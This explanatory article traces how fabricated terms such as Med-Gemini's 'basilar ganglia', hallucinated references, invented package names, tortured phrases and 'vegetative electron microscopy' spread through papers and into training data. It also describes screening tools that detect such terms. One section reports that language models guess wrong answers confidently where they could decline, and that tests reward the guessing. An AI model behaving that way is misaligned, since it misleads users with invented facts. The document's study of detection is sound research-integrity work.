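# How fabricated terms from machine output spread through scientific literature and into AI training data

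## From machine error to printed paper to training text

Software that scans, translates, paraphrases or generates text sometimes produces names for things that do not exist, and some of these names end up in scientific papers. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a Google paper on the Med-Gemini family of medical AI models, contains a small example. It includes a report that one of the models wrote from a head scan, which lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" among the findings. The brain has basal ganglia, which help with movement and learning, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia.

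The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error and told Google, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). Google first changed the word to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After Moore complained publicly, it restored the original word and added a caption. The caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription that the model had learned from its training data. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo. The two accounts differ on whether the model learned the error from people or joined two words that nobody had joined before.

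### What counts as a fabricated term

A fabricated term is a phrase, name or reference that looks like established knowledge but refers to nothing real. It may appear to name a body part, a disease, a laboratory method or a published paper. When it cites a paper that doesn't exist, it is usually called a hallucinated reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of references in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists one to "Nanda, N. (2023)" for an article on reverse-engineering part of the language model GPT-2. The name matches a well-known researcher in that field and the title suits his work, but the article does not exist.

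An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong year or a misspelt surname, is different because it still refers to something real, and a reader who knows the subject can correct it. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Google considered "basilar ganglia" a harmless mistake, arguing that it had not changed the meaning of the report. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the Providence hospital system, disagreed: "Two letters, but it's a big deal." He has a point, since doctors treat problems in the basal ganglia and the basilar artery quite differently, and a reader of the report has to work out which one the term refers to.

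A fabricated term can reach print by accident, without any intent to deceive. Someone can also invent one on purpose without intending fraud. The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease, bixonimania, to test AI and described it in papers full of clues that they were fake, as she told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

Newly coined terms look just as odd at first as fabricated ones, but their inventors define them and they refer to something. For example, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) uses "digital fossil" to mean an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

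It can be hard to tell whether a term refers to anything, even where an official register exists. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made components that programmers install by name from public registries. An earlier version of the study listed 127 invented names that all five models had produced. When he checked against the live registries, the list shrank to 104, and 26 of the earlier entries turned out to be correct code that used a second name for a real package. Of the 2,282 names he finally counted as invented, someone had registered 25 within about six months, so those names now refer to something. The same problem arises with references to papers. An unmatched reference is one that a checking program could not find in its databases, but some unmatched references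 are to real works that the databases lack.

### How a language model comes to write about things that do not exist

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Its developers train it on a large body of text called the training corpus. For each passage in training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the continuation that actually came next, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. To write, the model predicts in the same way, the software adds one of the likely continuations to the text, and the cycle repeats.

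In this first stage of training, the model gets only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking sentences as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or closing brackets, because these follow regular patterns, but the examples are not enough for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's explanation, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

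The paper also contains a proof that errors of this kind follow from the training objective. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now set the model a yes/no test on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and count it as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues show that

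error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes/no test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at that threshold, and the authors argue that ordinary training keeps it small. With birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the model has no information about the dates, it can do little better than a coin flip on the yes/no test, so the first term on the right comes close to 1 and nearly everything it writes on the matter will be wrong. A related result puts a floor under the problem: if 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

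The proof assumes a training corpus with no errors. So a fabricated term in a model's output is not, by itself, evidence that the term was in the corpus, though people who find nonsense in a chatbot's answer often assume it came from there.

A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know", and developers try to teach this in later training. OpenAI argues that the usual tests undermine this training, since a wrong guess scores no lower than a blank. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent. o4-mini still ranks slightly higher if only right answers count, with 24 percent to the newer model's 22.

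Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. Signals for familiar names switch it off. The model declined a question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, but when researchers artificially activated the signal for a known answer, it responded that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when a model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. A fabricated term that has appeared in a few dozen papers might also cause this error, because a model could recognize the term even though there is nothing true to learn about it. That is a guess, since Anthropic's example concerned people's names.

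### The route from error to corpus

The term first appears as a machine error. A scanner may merge two columns of text, a translation program may choose the wrong word, a paraphrasing tool may replace a technical term with a loose synonym, or a language model may complete a sentence with a term that does not exist.

Next, an author puts the term in a paper. Many authors first post a preprint, a manuscript that other experts have not yet reviewed, on a server such as arXiv or bioRxiv, where moderators screen submissions briefly. A journal or conference then usually arranges peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the paper and advise whether to publish it. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship on them, submit papers through the same channels.

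Neither moderation nor peer review stops much of this material. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 78.8 percent of the non-existent references in manuscripts submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. arXiv's moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, and a reviewer who is judging an argument has little reason to look up every title. But some bad references could be recognized without looking them up. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports that two NeurIPS papers contained references with unfilled template text, including one to an author named "Firstname Lastname".

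Other authors may then copy the term, often along with part of an earlier paper's reference list. Citation indexes such as Google Scholar, which record which papers cite which, store it too. They can create an entry for a work merely because some paper cites it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only as references in other papers. Someone who searches for such a title to check it will get a result.

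Web crawlers collect the pages. The best known archive of crawled pages is Common Crawl, which is public and supplies much of the text in many training corpora. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a single monthly release of 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed, gathered in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The crawler had already visited the rest, roughly two thirds, so a page containing a fabricated term can appear in many monthly archives. Common Crawl openly offers website owners a guide to staying visible in "the crawl that trains" AI systems. Developers filter this material heavily before training, so a page in the archive may never have been used to train a model.

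In the last two steps, a developer trains a new model on the collected text, and the model writes the term for a new author, who may publish it. Zhao and colleagues expect this to happen with hallucinated references, because developers often train models on the same open-access papers that the researchers audited. They measured the spread of these references as far as the indexes, but did not run an experiment to test their argument that the references return through training.

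### Four ways for the same term to recur

If the same odd term turns up in forty papers and in the answers of three chatbots, there are several possible explanations. People may have copied it from one another. The same tool may have made the same error independently for many users. A chatbot may have found the term by retrieval, which means looking up documents while it answers, often by live web search. Or a model may have learned the term in training. Only the last completes the path from machine error to published paper to training data, but the other three can look very similar.

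Copying leaves traces around the term. If two papers share a fabricated reference and also share its wrong page number, or the same neighbouring references in the same order, the later author probably took it from the earlier one or from a common source. Repetition is some evidence too. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and checked them against three databases. Where at least three models gave the same work, it was real 95.6 percent of the time. Where one model repeated a reference in at least two runs of the same prompt, the figure was 88.9 percent. So models that agree on a reference have mostly agreed on a real one, and a fabricated title that appears word for word in several papers deserves a search for a common source. It is not proof of copying, because the remaining 4.4 percent are cases where several models converged on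 something that the checker could not confirm. (Some of those may be real works. In a sample of 75 references that the checker had classed as hallucinated, a second check found 8 that existed.)

Different models can produce the same non-existent package names without copying from one another. Churilov gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from four companies, and all five produced the same 104 non-existent names. He offers two explanations. Tutorials and forum posts that every company trains on may refer to packages by informal names, which the models then learn. Or the models may extend a naming convention too far. The web framework Ember, for example, has modules with names such as "@ember/service" that look installable but come only inside its main package, and a model could make that error without having seen it. Both explanations may be true, and his data cannot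 show how much each contributes. More than half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a real package, which fits a near miss by each model about as well as it fits a common typo in tutorials.

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. A dissertation title is close to arbitrary, so many wrong answers are equally plausible and independent errors are unlikely to match. Package names follow conventions that leave only a few plausible wrong answers. Repetition therefore seems to be stronger evidence of contact when the repeated item contains more arbitrary detail. A fake reference with four authors, a long title and a page range is very unlikely to arise twice by chance, while "basilar" for "basal" could arise independently many times.

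The most direct check for independent error is to run the tool again on the original input and see whether the error comes back. This works well for a scanner or a paraphrasing program. For a language model, one also has to show that the term was not in its training text. Dates can help, because each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if nobody has registered it or if it was first registered after the model's cutoff, on the reasoning that the model could not have been trained on it. But a tutorial can mention a package that nobody ever registered, as Churilov's first explanation supposes, so the cutoff should be compared with the date on which the name first appeared in public text.

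Retrieval is the easiest of the four to test if the chatbot's web search can be switched off. If the term then disappears from the answers, it came from retrieval, and if it stays, the model either learned it or is producing it afresh. Timing also helps separate retrieval from learning, because a retrieved term can appear in answers within days of a page going online, while a learned one can appear only in a new model. None of the three chatbots in the dissertation test searched the web, so retrieval cannot explain their wrong titles.

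Learning is the hardest step to establish. The usual method is to take models from before and after the term entered the likely training text, give each a passage that leads up to the term, and see which ones complete it with the term. Researchers then look for the term in whatever is known of the models' training text. Snoswell and colleagues did this for "vegetative electron microscopy", a kind of microscopy that does not exist. The method's obvious weakness is that newer models also tend to be larger and differ from older ones in many other ways. Companies also rarely publish their training text, so searching it is often guesswork. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the documents that contain the term, but the cost mostly limits this to small models.

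In its caption about Med-Gemini, Google claims that the model learned "basilar ganglia" from its training reports, but doesn't say how often the term appears in them. The model could also have made the error independently, because "basilar" is an ordinary word in radiology. For example, a radiologist's chest report in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* correctly notes "left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the lung. A model could have applied the word to the ganglia without ever having seen the two together. Google has the training reports and could check by searching them for the term.

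## Tortured phrases: how paraphrasing software makes them and how screening finds them

Paraphrasing software is easier to study than Google's medical models because anyone can test it by entering a sentence and reading the output. Dishonest authors use it to disguise copied text, and this has put thousands of fabricated terms into print. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave these terms their name. A tortured phrase is a standard technical term garbled by synonym replacement, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

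### One sentence through a paraphrasing tool

In Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuths use 'tortured phrases' to find research fraud*, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac says that such a paper usually starts with someone in a hurry to deliver a manuscript, who picks five or six papers of interest, copies their abstracts and puts the text through paraphrasing software. Plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin search for identical text, so they find less as the software replaces more words. Tests in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) confirmed this decline.

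Cabanac and his co-authors found a passage of this kind in a 2021 paper on logistics and traced it to an abstract about classifying Turkish tweets. The original sentence begins "Four different sector tweet datasets are vectorized with Word Embedding model". The rest of it describes classifying the tweets with two standard methods, a support vector machine and random forests, and comparing the results. The logistics paper has "Tweet information sets a vector of four different offices, contrasted and the outcomes", and ends the passage with "the arbitrary timberland arrangement in Word".

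Most of the damage comes from replacing one word at a time. "Datasets" became "information sets", "compared" became "contrasted" and "results" became "outcomes", which is clumsy but still readable. Technical terms fare worse. A random forest is a machine-learning method that trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. The software replaced "random" and "forest" with separate synonyms, producing "arbitrary timberland", which is not the name of any method. It also split up "word embedding", a way of representing words as lists of numbers, by changing "embedding" to "installed" and moving "Word" to the end of the sentence.

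Synonyms alone don't explain the scrambled word order. Cabanac and colleagues thought the text might have been machine-translated into another language and back, or run through some other rewriting tool. Elsewhere in the same paper, "CNN", which stands for convolutional neural network in the source, has become "Cable News Network (CNN)", but the numbers didn't change. The source gives accuracies of 89.97 percent for banking and 84.02 percent for football, and the logistics paper gives the same figures for "the financial area" and "soccer", so anyone with both texts can see where the passage came from.

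A reader who knows machine learning can usually decode "arbitrary timberland", but in medicine the original meaning may be lost. Retraction Watch's *plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) quotes the opening of one abstract: "Tumor growth is the real reason for death on the planet". The sentence goes on to call "lung disease" the most common type of tumor growth, where the original phrase must have been "lung cancer". Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases* discusses a paper on coronary arteries which states that treating "weakness" would reduce "dreariness and mortality". "Dreariness" stands for "morbidity", the medical term for illness. "Weakness" may stand for "anemia", but one can't be sure without the source text.

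### How the pattern came to light

Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov came across the first tortured phrases by chance while reviewing recent publications. They then used these to find papers containing others. On 25 May 2021 they searched for 30 of the phrases in Dimensions, a database that indexes the full text of scholarly papers. The journal with the most matches was Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

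They collected the dates of 1,078 articles that the journal had published since February 2018. The median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days in the 2018 to 2020 volumes and 25 days in early 2021. Thirty papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates to within a day, though they belonged to three special issues and the regular section. They estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles. The reference list of one, on blockchain, contains works that do not exist and seems to have gone through the paraphrasing tool as well. It credits an article to "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", presumably one surname and two of its synonyms.

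At first they suspected language models. To test this, they took the abstracts of 389 articles that the journal had accepted in under 30 days and ran them through a detector for text written by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It gave 81 percent of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3 percent of about 139,000 abstracts from Elsevier journals in general. But the detector also reacted to machine translation. None of 50 abstracts from applied mathematics journals scored that high in the original English, but 20 percent did after Google Translate had translated them into Chinese and back. So did 36 percent of 50 Chinese abstracts translated into English. The test therefore showed that something was wrong with the journal's abstracts, but not what had produced them. The detector could also miss garbled text. It gave a score of only 0.015 to a passage on robot football that contained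 the phrase "dark coherent regulators".

The researchers found a better explanation when they searched the web for rewriting tools. Spinbot, a free website online since at least 2011, replaces words with synonyms in texts of up to 10,000 characters. By entering the correct terms, the researchers could get the tortured versions back. Spinbot's output varies from run to run, so "big data" can become "enormous data", "huge data" or "large data".

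The 2021 preprint allowed for both explanations, but Cabanac has since rejected the first. In October 2025, the publisher Sage retracted the paper on coronary arteries and suggested in its notice that a large language model had produced the phrases. Cabanac objected that his team could reproduce tortured phrases with Spinbot but not with language models, and Sage corrected the notice in January 2026. Retraction Watch adds that the paper came out in February 2022, months before ChatGPT. The attempt to reproduce the phrases is a direct test, but the date is weak evidence because GPT-2 and GPT-3 already existed.

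A language model can produce tortured phrases when told to. In *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, Besançon (2025) had one replace every word of his abstract with a synonym, and "visualization concepts" became "depiction notions". Cabanac's result is therefore best read as describing ordinary use, in which nobody asks the model to avoid the standard term.

### How the Problematic Paper Screener works

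The three researchers search for tortured phrases with the Problematic Paper Screener (2021), a public website that also has other detectors, including one for nonsense papers from the joke program SCIgen. Its tortured-phrase detector works as follows.

Screening starts from a list of fingerprints, which are known odd phrases used as search queries, each paired with the term a reader would expect. Many fingerprints have conditions, which are publicly listed in the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*. For example, "bosom" counts only if the paper also contains "breast", and "profound learning" only if it also contains "deep learning". Other fingerprints allow a few words between the parts of a phrase.

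The Screener then sends the fingerprints to Dimensions. According to *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2025), the tool was searching 130 million publications every week by January 2025. Its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* currently lists a paper if it contains at least five tortured phrases, or a single one that is beyond doubt, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise".

A person then has to read the paper and decide whether the phrases are garbled terms. If they are, the reader posts a comment on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published work, quoting the phrases and the terms they replace. Readers often notice new phrases while doing this. The administrators add the promising ones to the list if they seem unlikely to produce many false alarms, and the next search includes them.

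Users are slow to assess the papers that the Screener flags. By October 2021 its detectors had together listed 2,088 suspect papers. Users had judged 744 of them problematic and had not yet assessed the other 1,344 (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*).

The website searches only published work and does not accept uploads. Publishers can download the list and check manuscripts against it before publication. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Springer Nature, Wiley, IEEE and about ten other publishers that use the Screener in some way.

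### How many papers it has found

In October 2021 the list had 276 phrases, and screening for them had found 1,694 papers. By early 2025 the list had 6,545 phrases and screening had found 18,582 papers, most or all containing at least five of the phrases. Publishers had retracted only about 2,900 of those papers, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025). The list passed 7,000 phrases later in 2025 and 8,000 by February 2026.

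The Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* lists flagged papers by publisher. In the latest count, from 21 September 2026, the 50 publishers at the top of its table had about 26,300 flagged papers, of which about 9,300 had been retracted. The share retracted has risen from roughly 16 to 35 percent in under two years. The true share is somewhat higher, because some publishers mark retractions on their own websites and never update the central record. IEEE, the engineering society, has the most flagged papers (8,815), followed by Springer Nature (5,515) and Elsevier (2,965). Elsevier has retracted 388 of the 409 flagged papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

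These totals don't show how fast the practice is growing, because each new fingerprint also brings up old papers. *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022) gives a better guide, with yearly counts that all use the same list and threshold. It reports 416 papers from 2018 with at least two tortured phrases, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021. The rise is steep, but the 2021 figure is still fewer than three in every 10,000 papers.

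Some conferences are far worse than the average. In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac looked for the worst one and found an IEEE meeting held in Ethiopia in January 2024. Of its 324 papers, 260 contained nonsensical text, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. It is hard to see how a reviewer could read these papers without noticing the language, though a fake reference is easy to miss. Of the 134 reviewers the conference listed, 31 had written papers criticized on PubPeer over research integrity.

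### How far to trust a match

A single match is weak evidence of paraphrasing software, because some listed phrases also have ordinary meanings. "Brain organization" is on the list as a garbling of "neural network" and appears in 25,353 papers, many of which must be about the organization of the brain. "Corvus corone" stands for the crow search algorithm, an optimization method, but it is also the Latin name of the carrion crow. According to the Screener, the papers it lists are 3 percent of all papers with at least one match. It lists about 26,000, so something like 900,000 papers would contain a listed phrase, and most of them are probably innocent.

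Several matches in one paper are stronger evidence than one. Cabanac told The Transmitter, in *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, that one awkward phrase may be a coincidence or a sign that the author struggles with English, but the autism paper had 25. Besançon doubts that poor English explains even single phrases, since researchers who aren't native speakers still tend to know the standard terms of their own field.

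In 2022 the team used a threshold of two phrases. Hautemulle reports that at least 98 percent of the papers that met it turned out on reassessment to be genuine plagiarism. The list had 550 phrases then. It now has more than 8,000, some as ordinary as "heart ailments", so an honest paper is much more likely to contain two by accident. The 98 percent rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for today's list, and it makes sense that the threshold rose to five phrases as the list grew. The rate also covers only the papers that the search found, so it doesn't measure how many the search missed.

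Quotation causes a different kind of false alarm, because a phrase search cannot distinguish a paper that uses "arbitrary timberland" as a technical term from one that discusses it as an error. Besançon expected the Screener to flag his own essay, which is full of examples, and relied on the human check to clear it. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because an article about tortured phrases will probably quote more than five.

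The matching itself can also go wrong. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wrote a program that applies the list directly to an article's text, without going through Dimensions. It uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match several forms of a phrase. They tried it on articles Hindawi published from 2020 to 2022. The program flagged 2,455 articles, 1,948 of which the Screener had also flagged. Together the two methods flagged 3,371 articles, so they agreed on 58 percent.

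That is low for two programs working from the same list. The researchers checked the top 200 results by hand, and both methods had agreed on the phrases in 100 of them. In 48 cases the Screener was wrong, mostly because of how Dimensions indexes and searches text. For example, it ignores punctuation, so the last word of one sentence and the first word of the next can form a "phrase". In the other 52 the new program had missed something, partly because it skips figures, tables and references and partly because of faults in the list. The benchmark measures how reliably the programs find listed phrases, not whether the articles were plagiarized, and its error rates can't be compared with the 98 percent.

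### Looking for phrases that nobody has listed

The list contains only phrases that somebody has already noticed. Most of the volunteers work in science and engineering, so those subjects dominate it. In early 2025, only 42 of the 6,545 fingerprints came from the humanities and social sciences.

Abbreviations offer one way around this. Paraphrasing software often changes a term but leaves the abbreviation after it alone, producing phrases like "World Exchange Association (WTO)". Clausse and colleagues ran 135 abbreviated terms from two social science thesauri through SpinBot. It altered 121, and a search for the altered versions matched 543 documents. After filtering and reading these and the 107 matches for the 42 older fingerprints, they identified 26 problematic documents.

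They also had a program look for any mismatch between a term and its abbreviation in a German repository of social science papers. The team had checked 5,048 of the 9,322 hits by the time of writing, and most were false alarms, such as "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", where the abbreviation comes from the French name. They found five more problematic documents. Social science vocabulary is also less fixed than engineering vocabulary. For example, the team at first took "internal war" for a tortured "civil war", but both are real concepts.

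Language models allow a more general search. Some models learn by filling in hidden words, so a researcher can hide a word in a paper and check what probability the model assigns to the original word. Words in tortured phrases should get low probabilities, because scientists rarely put them together. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, compared several methods and got the best results with this one, combining the scores of single words into a score for the whole phrase. It found 87 percent of the tortured phrases in their data, but only 61 percent of the phrases it flagged were tortured, so experts still need to check the results.

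Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, tried to go further and recover the original term. They score a phrase with SciBERT, a model trained on about 1.14 million scientific papers. The software splits the phrase into N words or word fragments t₁ to t_N, hides each in turn and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | the surrounding text)

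Genuine scientific terms score around −4.5. With natural logarithms, that is a typical probability of about 1 in 90 for each fragment. Most tortured phrases score below −9, and the screen flags everything below −8, or about 1 in 3,000. A cut-off of −5 would also catch rare but legitimate terms such as "eigenvalue decomposition", while −13 would miss too many tortured phrases. The cut-off is fixed because comparing phrases with the paper's own average would make every phrase look normal in a paper that is garbled throughout.

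For each flagged phrase, the system searches a collection of genuine papers for the likely source, finds the most similar sentence in it, and picks the one to five consecutive words closest in meaning to the phrase. In the paper's example, "malignant growth cell lines" scores −11.2, and the system recovers "cancer cell lines".

On 300 test sentences, the system recovered the right term 23.67 percent of the time. SciBERT alone, without a source document, never did. It tended to produce reasonable English instead, such as "huge data" for "colossal data", where the original was "big data". The source document clearly helps, but 23.67 percent is a modest result on a favorable test. The authors supplied the correct source for each sentence, so the system did not have to find it, and they had created 60 percent of the sentences artificially with a thesaurus. They also counted it as a success when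 the system traced "synthetic cognition" to "intelligence demonstrated", although the expected term was presumably "artificial intelligence".

An editor may find the likely source more useful than the restored term, because two passages side by side are much better evidence of plagiarism than an improbability score. However, the system can find only sources in its collection, and a copied passage may come from outside it.

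### What fluent language models change

All of these methods work only when the paraphrasing is bad. A plagiarist today can ask a chatbot to reword a passage, and the chatbot will probably leave "random forest" alone because the two words occur together so often in its training text. The resulting paper is no sounder than the logistics paper, since its author still copied the work and may have done no research, but it contains no tortured phrases that a phrase list could match.

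The Screener also searches for text that careless authors copied from a chatbot along with its answer, such as "Regenerate Response", the label of a ChatGPT button. By January 2025 it had found just over 70 papers this way, compared with nearly 19,000 containing five or more tortured phrases. Cabanac and Labbé call the 70 "the tip of the tip of the iceberg", since anyone who rereads the paper once will delete such text. A tortured phrase is more likely to survive a rereading, particularly if the author doesn't know the field.

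The older tools have not disappeared yet. The Screener's September 2026 figures include 657 flagged papers from a single computing conference held in 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out. If the numbers fall in later years, fewer people may be plagiarizing, or they may have switched to better software, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

### Copied from paper to paper, or made afresh?

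The same phrases recur in thousands of papers, and most of the evidence suggests that the tools keep making them anew, rather than authors copying them from one another. Cabanac and his co-authors reproduced the printed phrases by entering the correct terms into Spinbot. The social science study is even better evidence because the researchers generated garbled terms first and then found some of them in print. Several other rewriting websites advertise that they run on Spinbot's software, so authors who believe they are using different tools can end up with the same errors.

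The variety of the phrases also fits this explanation. The table of examples in *Tortured phrases* lists "flag", "motion", "indicator" and "sign" for the "signal" in "signal to noise", and "clamor" and "commotion" for the "noise". If authors were copying the term from one another, one or two versions would probably dominate. The phrases usually appear in prose that is garbled throughout, as in the logistics paper, where somebody plainly processed whole passages. An author who had only picked up an odd term from another paper would use it in otherwise normal sentences.

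Some papers may contain a tortured phrase that the author copied from an earlier paper, but the Screener would probably miss them. A paper with one borrowed phrase would have only one match, which is below the threshold, as would hundreds of thousands of papers that contain a listed phrase for innocent reasons. The evidence is strong for papers with many phrases, but there is almost none for papers with one. Testing for copying would require taking fluent papers that contain a single unmistakable phrase and checking whether they cite an earlier paper that also contains it, which none of these studies did.

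Some authors defend their wording by saying that the phrases "already exist in the scientific literature", Cabanac told Retraction Watch. This is now true, though they have an obvious motive to say it. An honest newcomer who searches for a tortured phrase will find published papers that use it. Cabanac calls this a "normalization of deviance". He thinks that if enough such papers appear, language models may one day produce tortured phrases too.

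## A nonsense microscope: the case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Language models can already produce at least one fabricated term that has spread through published papers. About two dozen papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy" as if it were a laboratory method, but no such method exists. Scanning electron microscopy is a real method, in which a microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample to build up an image of its surface. In bacteriology, a "vegetative" cell is one that grows and divides, as opposed to a dormant spore.

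Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* calls "vegetative electron microscopy" a tortured phrase, but paraphrasing software probably didn't produce it, because "vegetative" is not a synonym of "scanning" or of any other word that usually comes before "electron microscopy". The two serious explanations are that software misread an old journal page and that someone mistranslated a Farsi word.

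### From a 1959 journal to 22 papers

The oldest known trace of the phrase is in a 1959 article in *Bacteriological Reviews*, a journal printed in two columns. A line in the left column ends with "vegetative", from the phrase "the vegetative cell wall", and the words "electron microscopy" appear directly opposite in the right column. If text-recognition software misses the gap between the columns, it reads straight across the page and joins "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to this fault in the digitized versions of two of the journal's papers from the 1950s. The error exists only in the text that the software extracted, not in the printed pages or scanned images. Search engines index this extracted text, and crawlers can collect it.

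The phrase appeared again in 2017 and 2019, in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. A third paper, from 2020, has it in the web version of the abstract but not in the PDF. Readers pointed this out in comments on Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, which brought the case to wide attention in February 2025.

The first person known to have questioned the phrase is a Russian chemist who comments on PubPeer as "Paralabrax clathratus". The chemist noticed it in *Photodegradation of ibuprofen laden-wastewater using sea-mud catalyst/H2O2 system*, a paper about removing a painkiller from hospital wastewater. A Springer Nature journal published the paper online on 3 October 2022, and the chemist commented on it on PubPeer that November. Alexander Magazinov, one of the three researchers who coined the term "tortured phrases", heard about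 the phrase from the chemist and searched Google Scholar, where he found several more papers that used it, most with authors from Iran.

Magazinov suggested the column error as the phrase's origin. He speculated to Retraction Watch that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the misread 1959 article and repeated it in text that an Iranian network of fraudsters then plagiarized from paper to paper. The phrase later became a fingerprint in the Problematic Paper Screener.

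In February 2025, Retraction Watch found nearly two dozen articles in Google Scholar that mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy" or a "vegetative electron microscope". Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers that April, which still seems to be the latest published figure. A search today would not give a comparable number, because many results would be articles about the phrase.

### Two columns or one dot

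The Farsi explanation came from a Reddit commenter after the Retraction Watch story reached the site. The commenter noted that "scanning electron microscope" in Farsi is "mikroskop elektroni robeshi", while "mikroskop elektroni royashi" would mean "vegetative electron microscope". In Persian script the two adjectives differ by one letter, and in the middle of a word those letters differ only in whether they have one dot below or two. An author who types the wrong letter therefore gets a real word that any dictionary or translation program will render as "vegetative".

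This explains why so many of the papers have Iranian authors, and it fits the way they use the phrase. Commenters on the Language Hat blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* found on Google Scholar that many of the papers print the abbreviation SEM beside it. One describes "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM) (PHILIPS model, XL-30)". SEM stands for scanning electron microscopy, so these authors evidently used a normal instrument and misnamed it. The ibuprofen paper's abstract likewise refers to "SEM-mapping".

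The dates are also consistent with a machine translation error. The paper came out in 2017, two years before GPT-2 and five before ChatGPT. No chatbot could then have written a convincing passage about microscopy, but machine translation was already common. One commenter at Language Hat argued that a human translator would have noticed that the words didn't match the abbreviation, which translation programs often miss. Another, who had made plenty of translation errors, thought a human could easily have made this one.

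Machine translation can produce nonsense like this. The Reddit commenter gave the example of a Chinese political slogan about cultivating morality and educating people, which has sometimes come out in English as "Khalid ents". The program mistakes two of the characters for part of the name Khalid and translates the other two as "tree people".

The column error explains much less about the papers. It doesn't explain why the authors are mostly Iranian, or why the phrase appears exactly where "scanning electron microscopy" belongs. The match with the 1959 article is also weaker evidence than it appears. Both halves of the phrase are common in bacteriology, and the scanned archives contain an enormous number of line breaks, so a search for the phrase had a fair chance of finding an accidental match. The commenters mention a similar find, "shake my booty" in an 1863 English edition of *Don Quixote*.

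Snoswell and colleagues accept both explanations and describe the case as "a remarkable coincidence of unrelated errors". On their account, misread columns put the phrase into the digitized record, and a translation error between two Farsi words that differ by one dot put it into the Iranian papers. The two errors may also have reinforced each other. A commenter at Language Hat imagined an overworked translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it, finds the 1959 article and leaves it in. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it.

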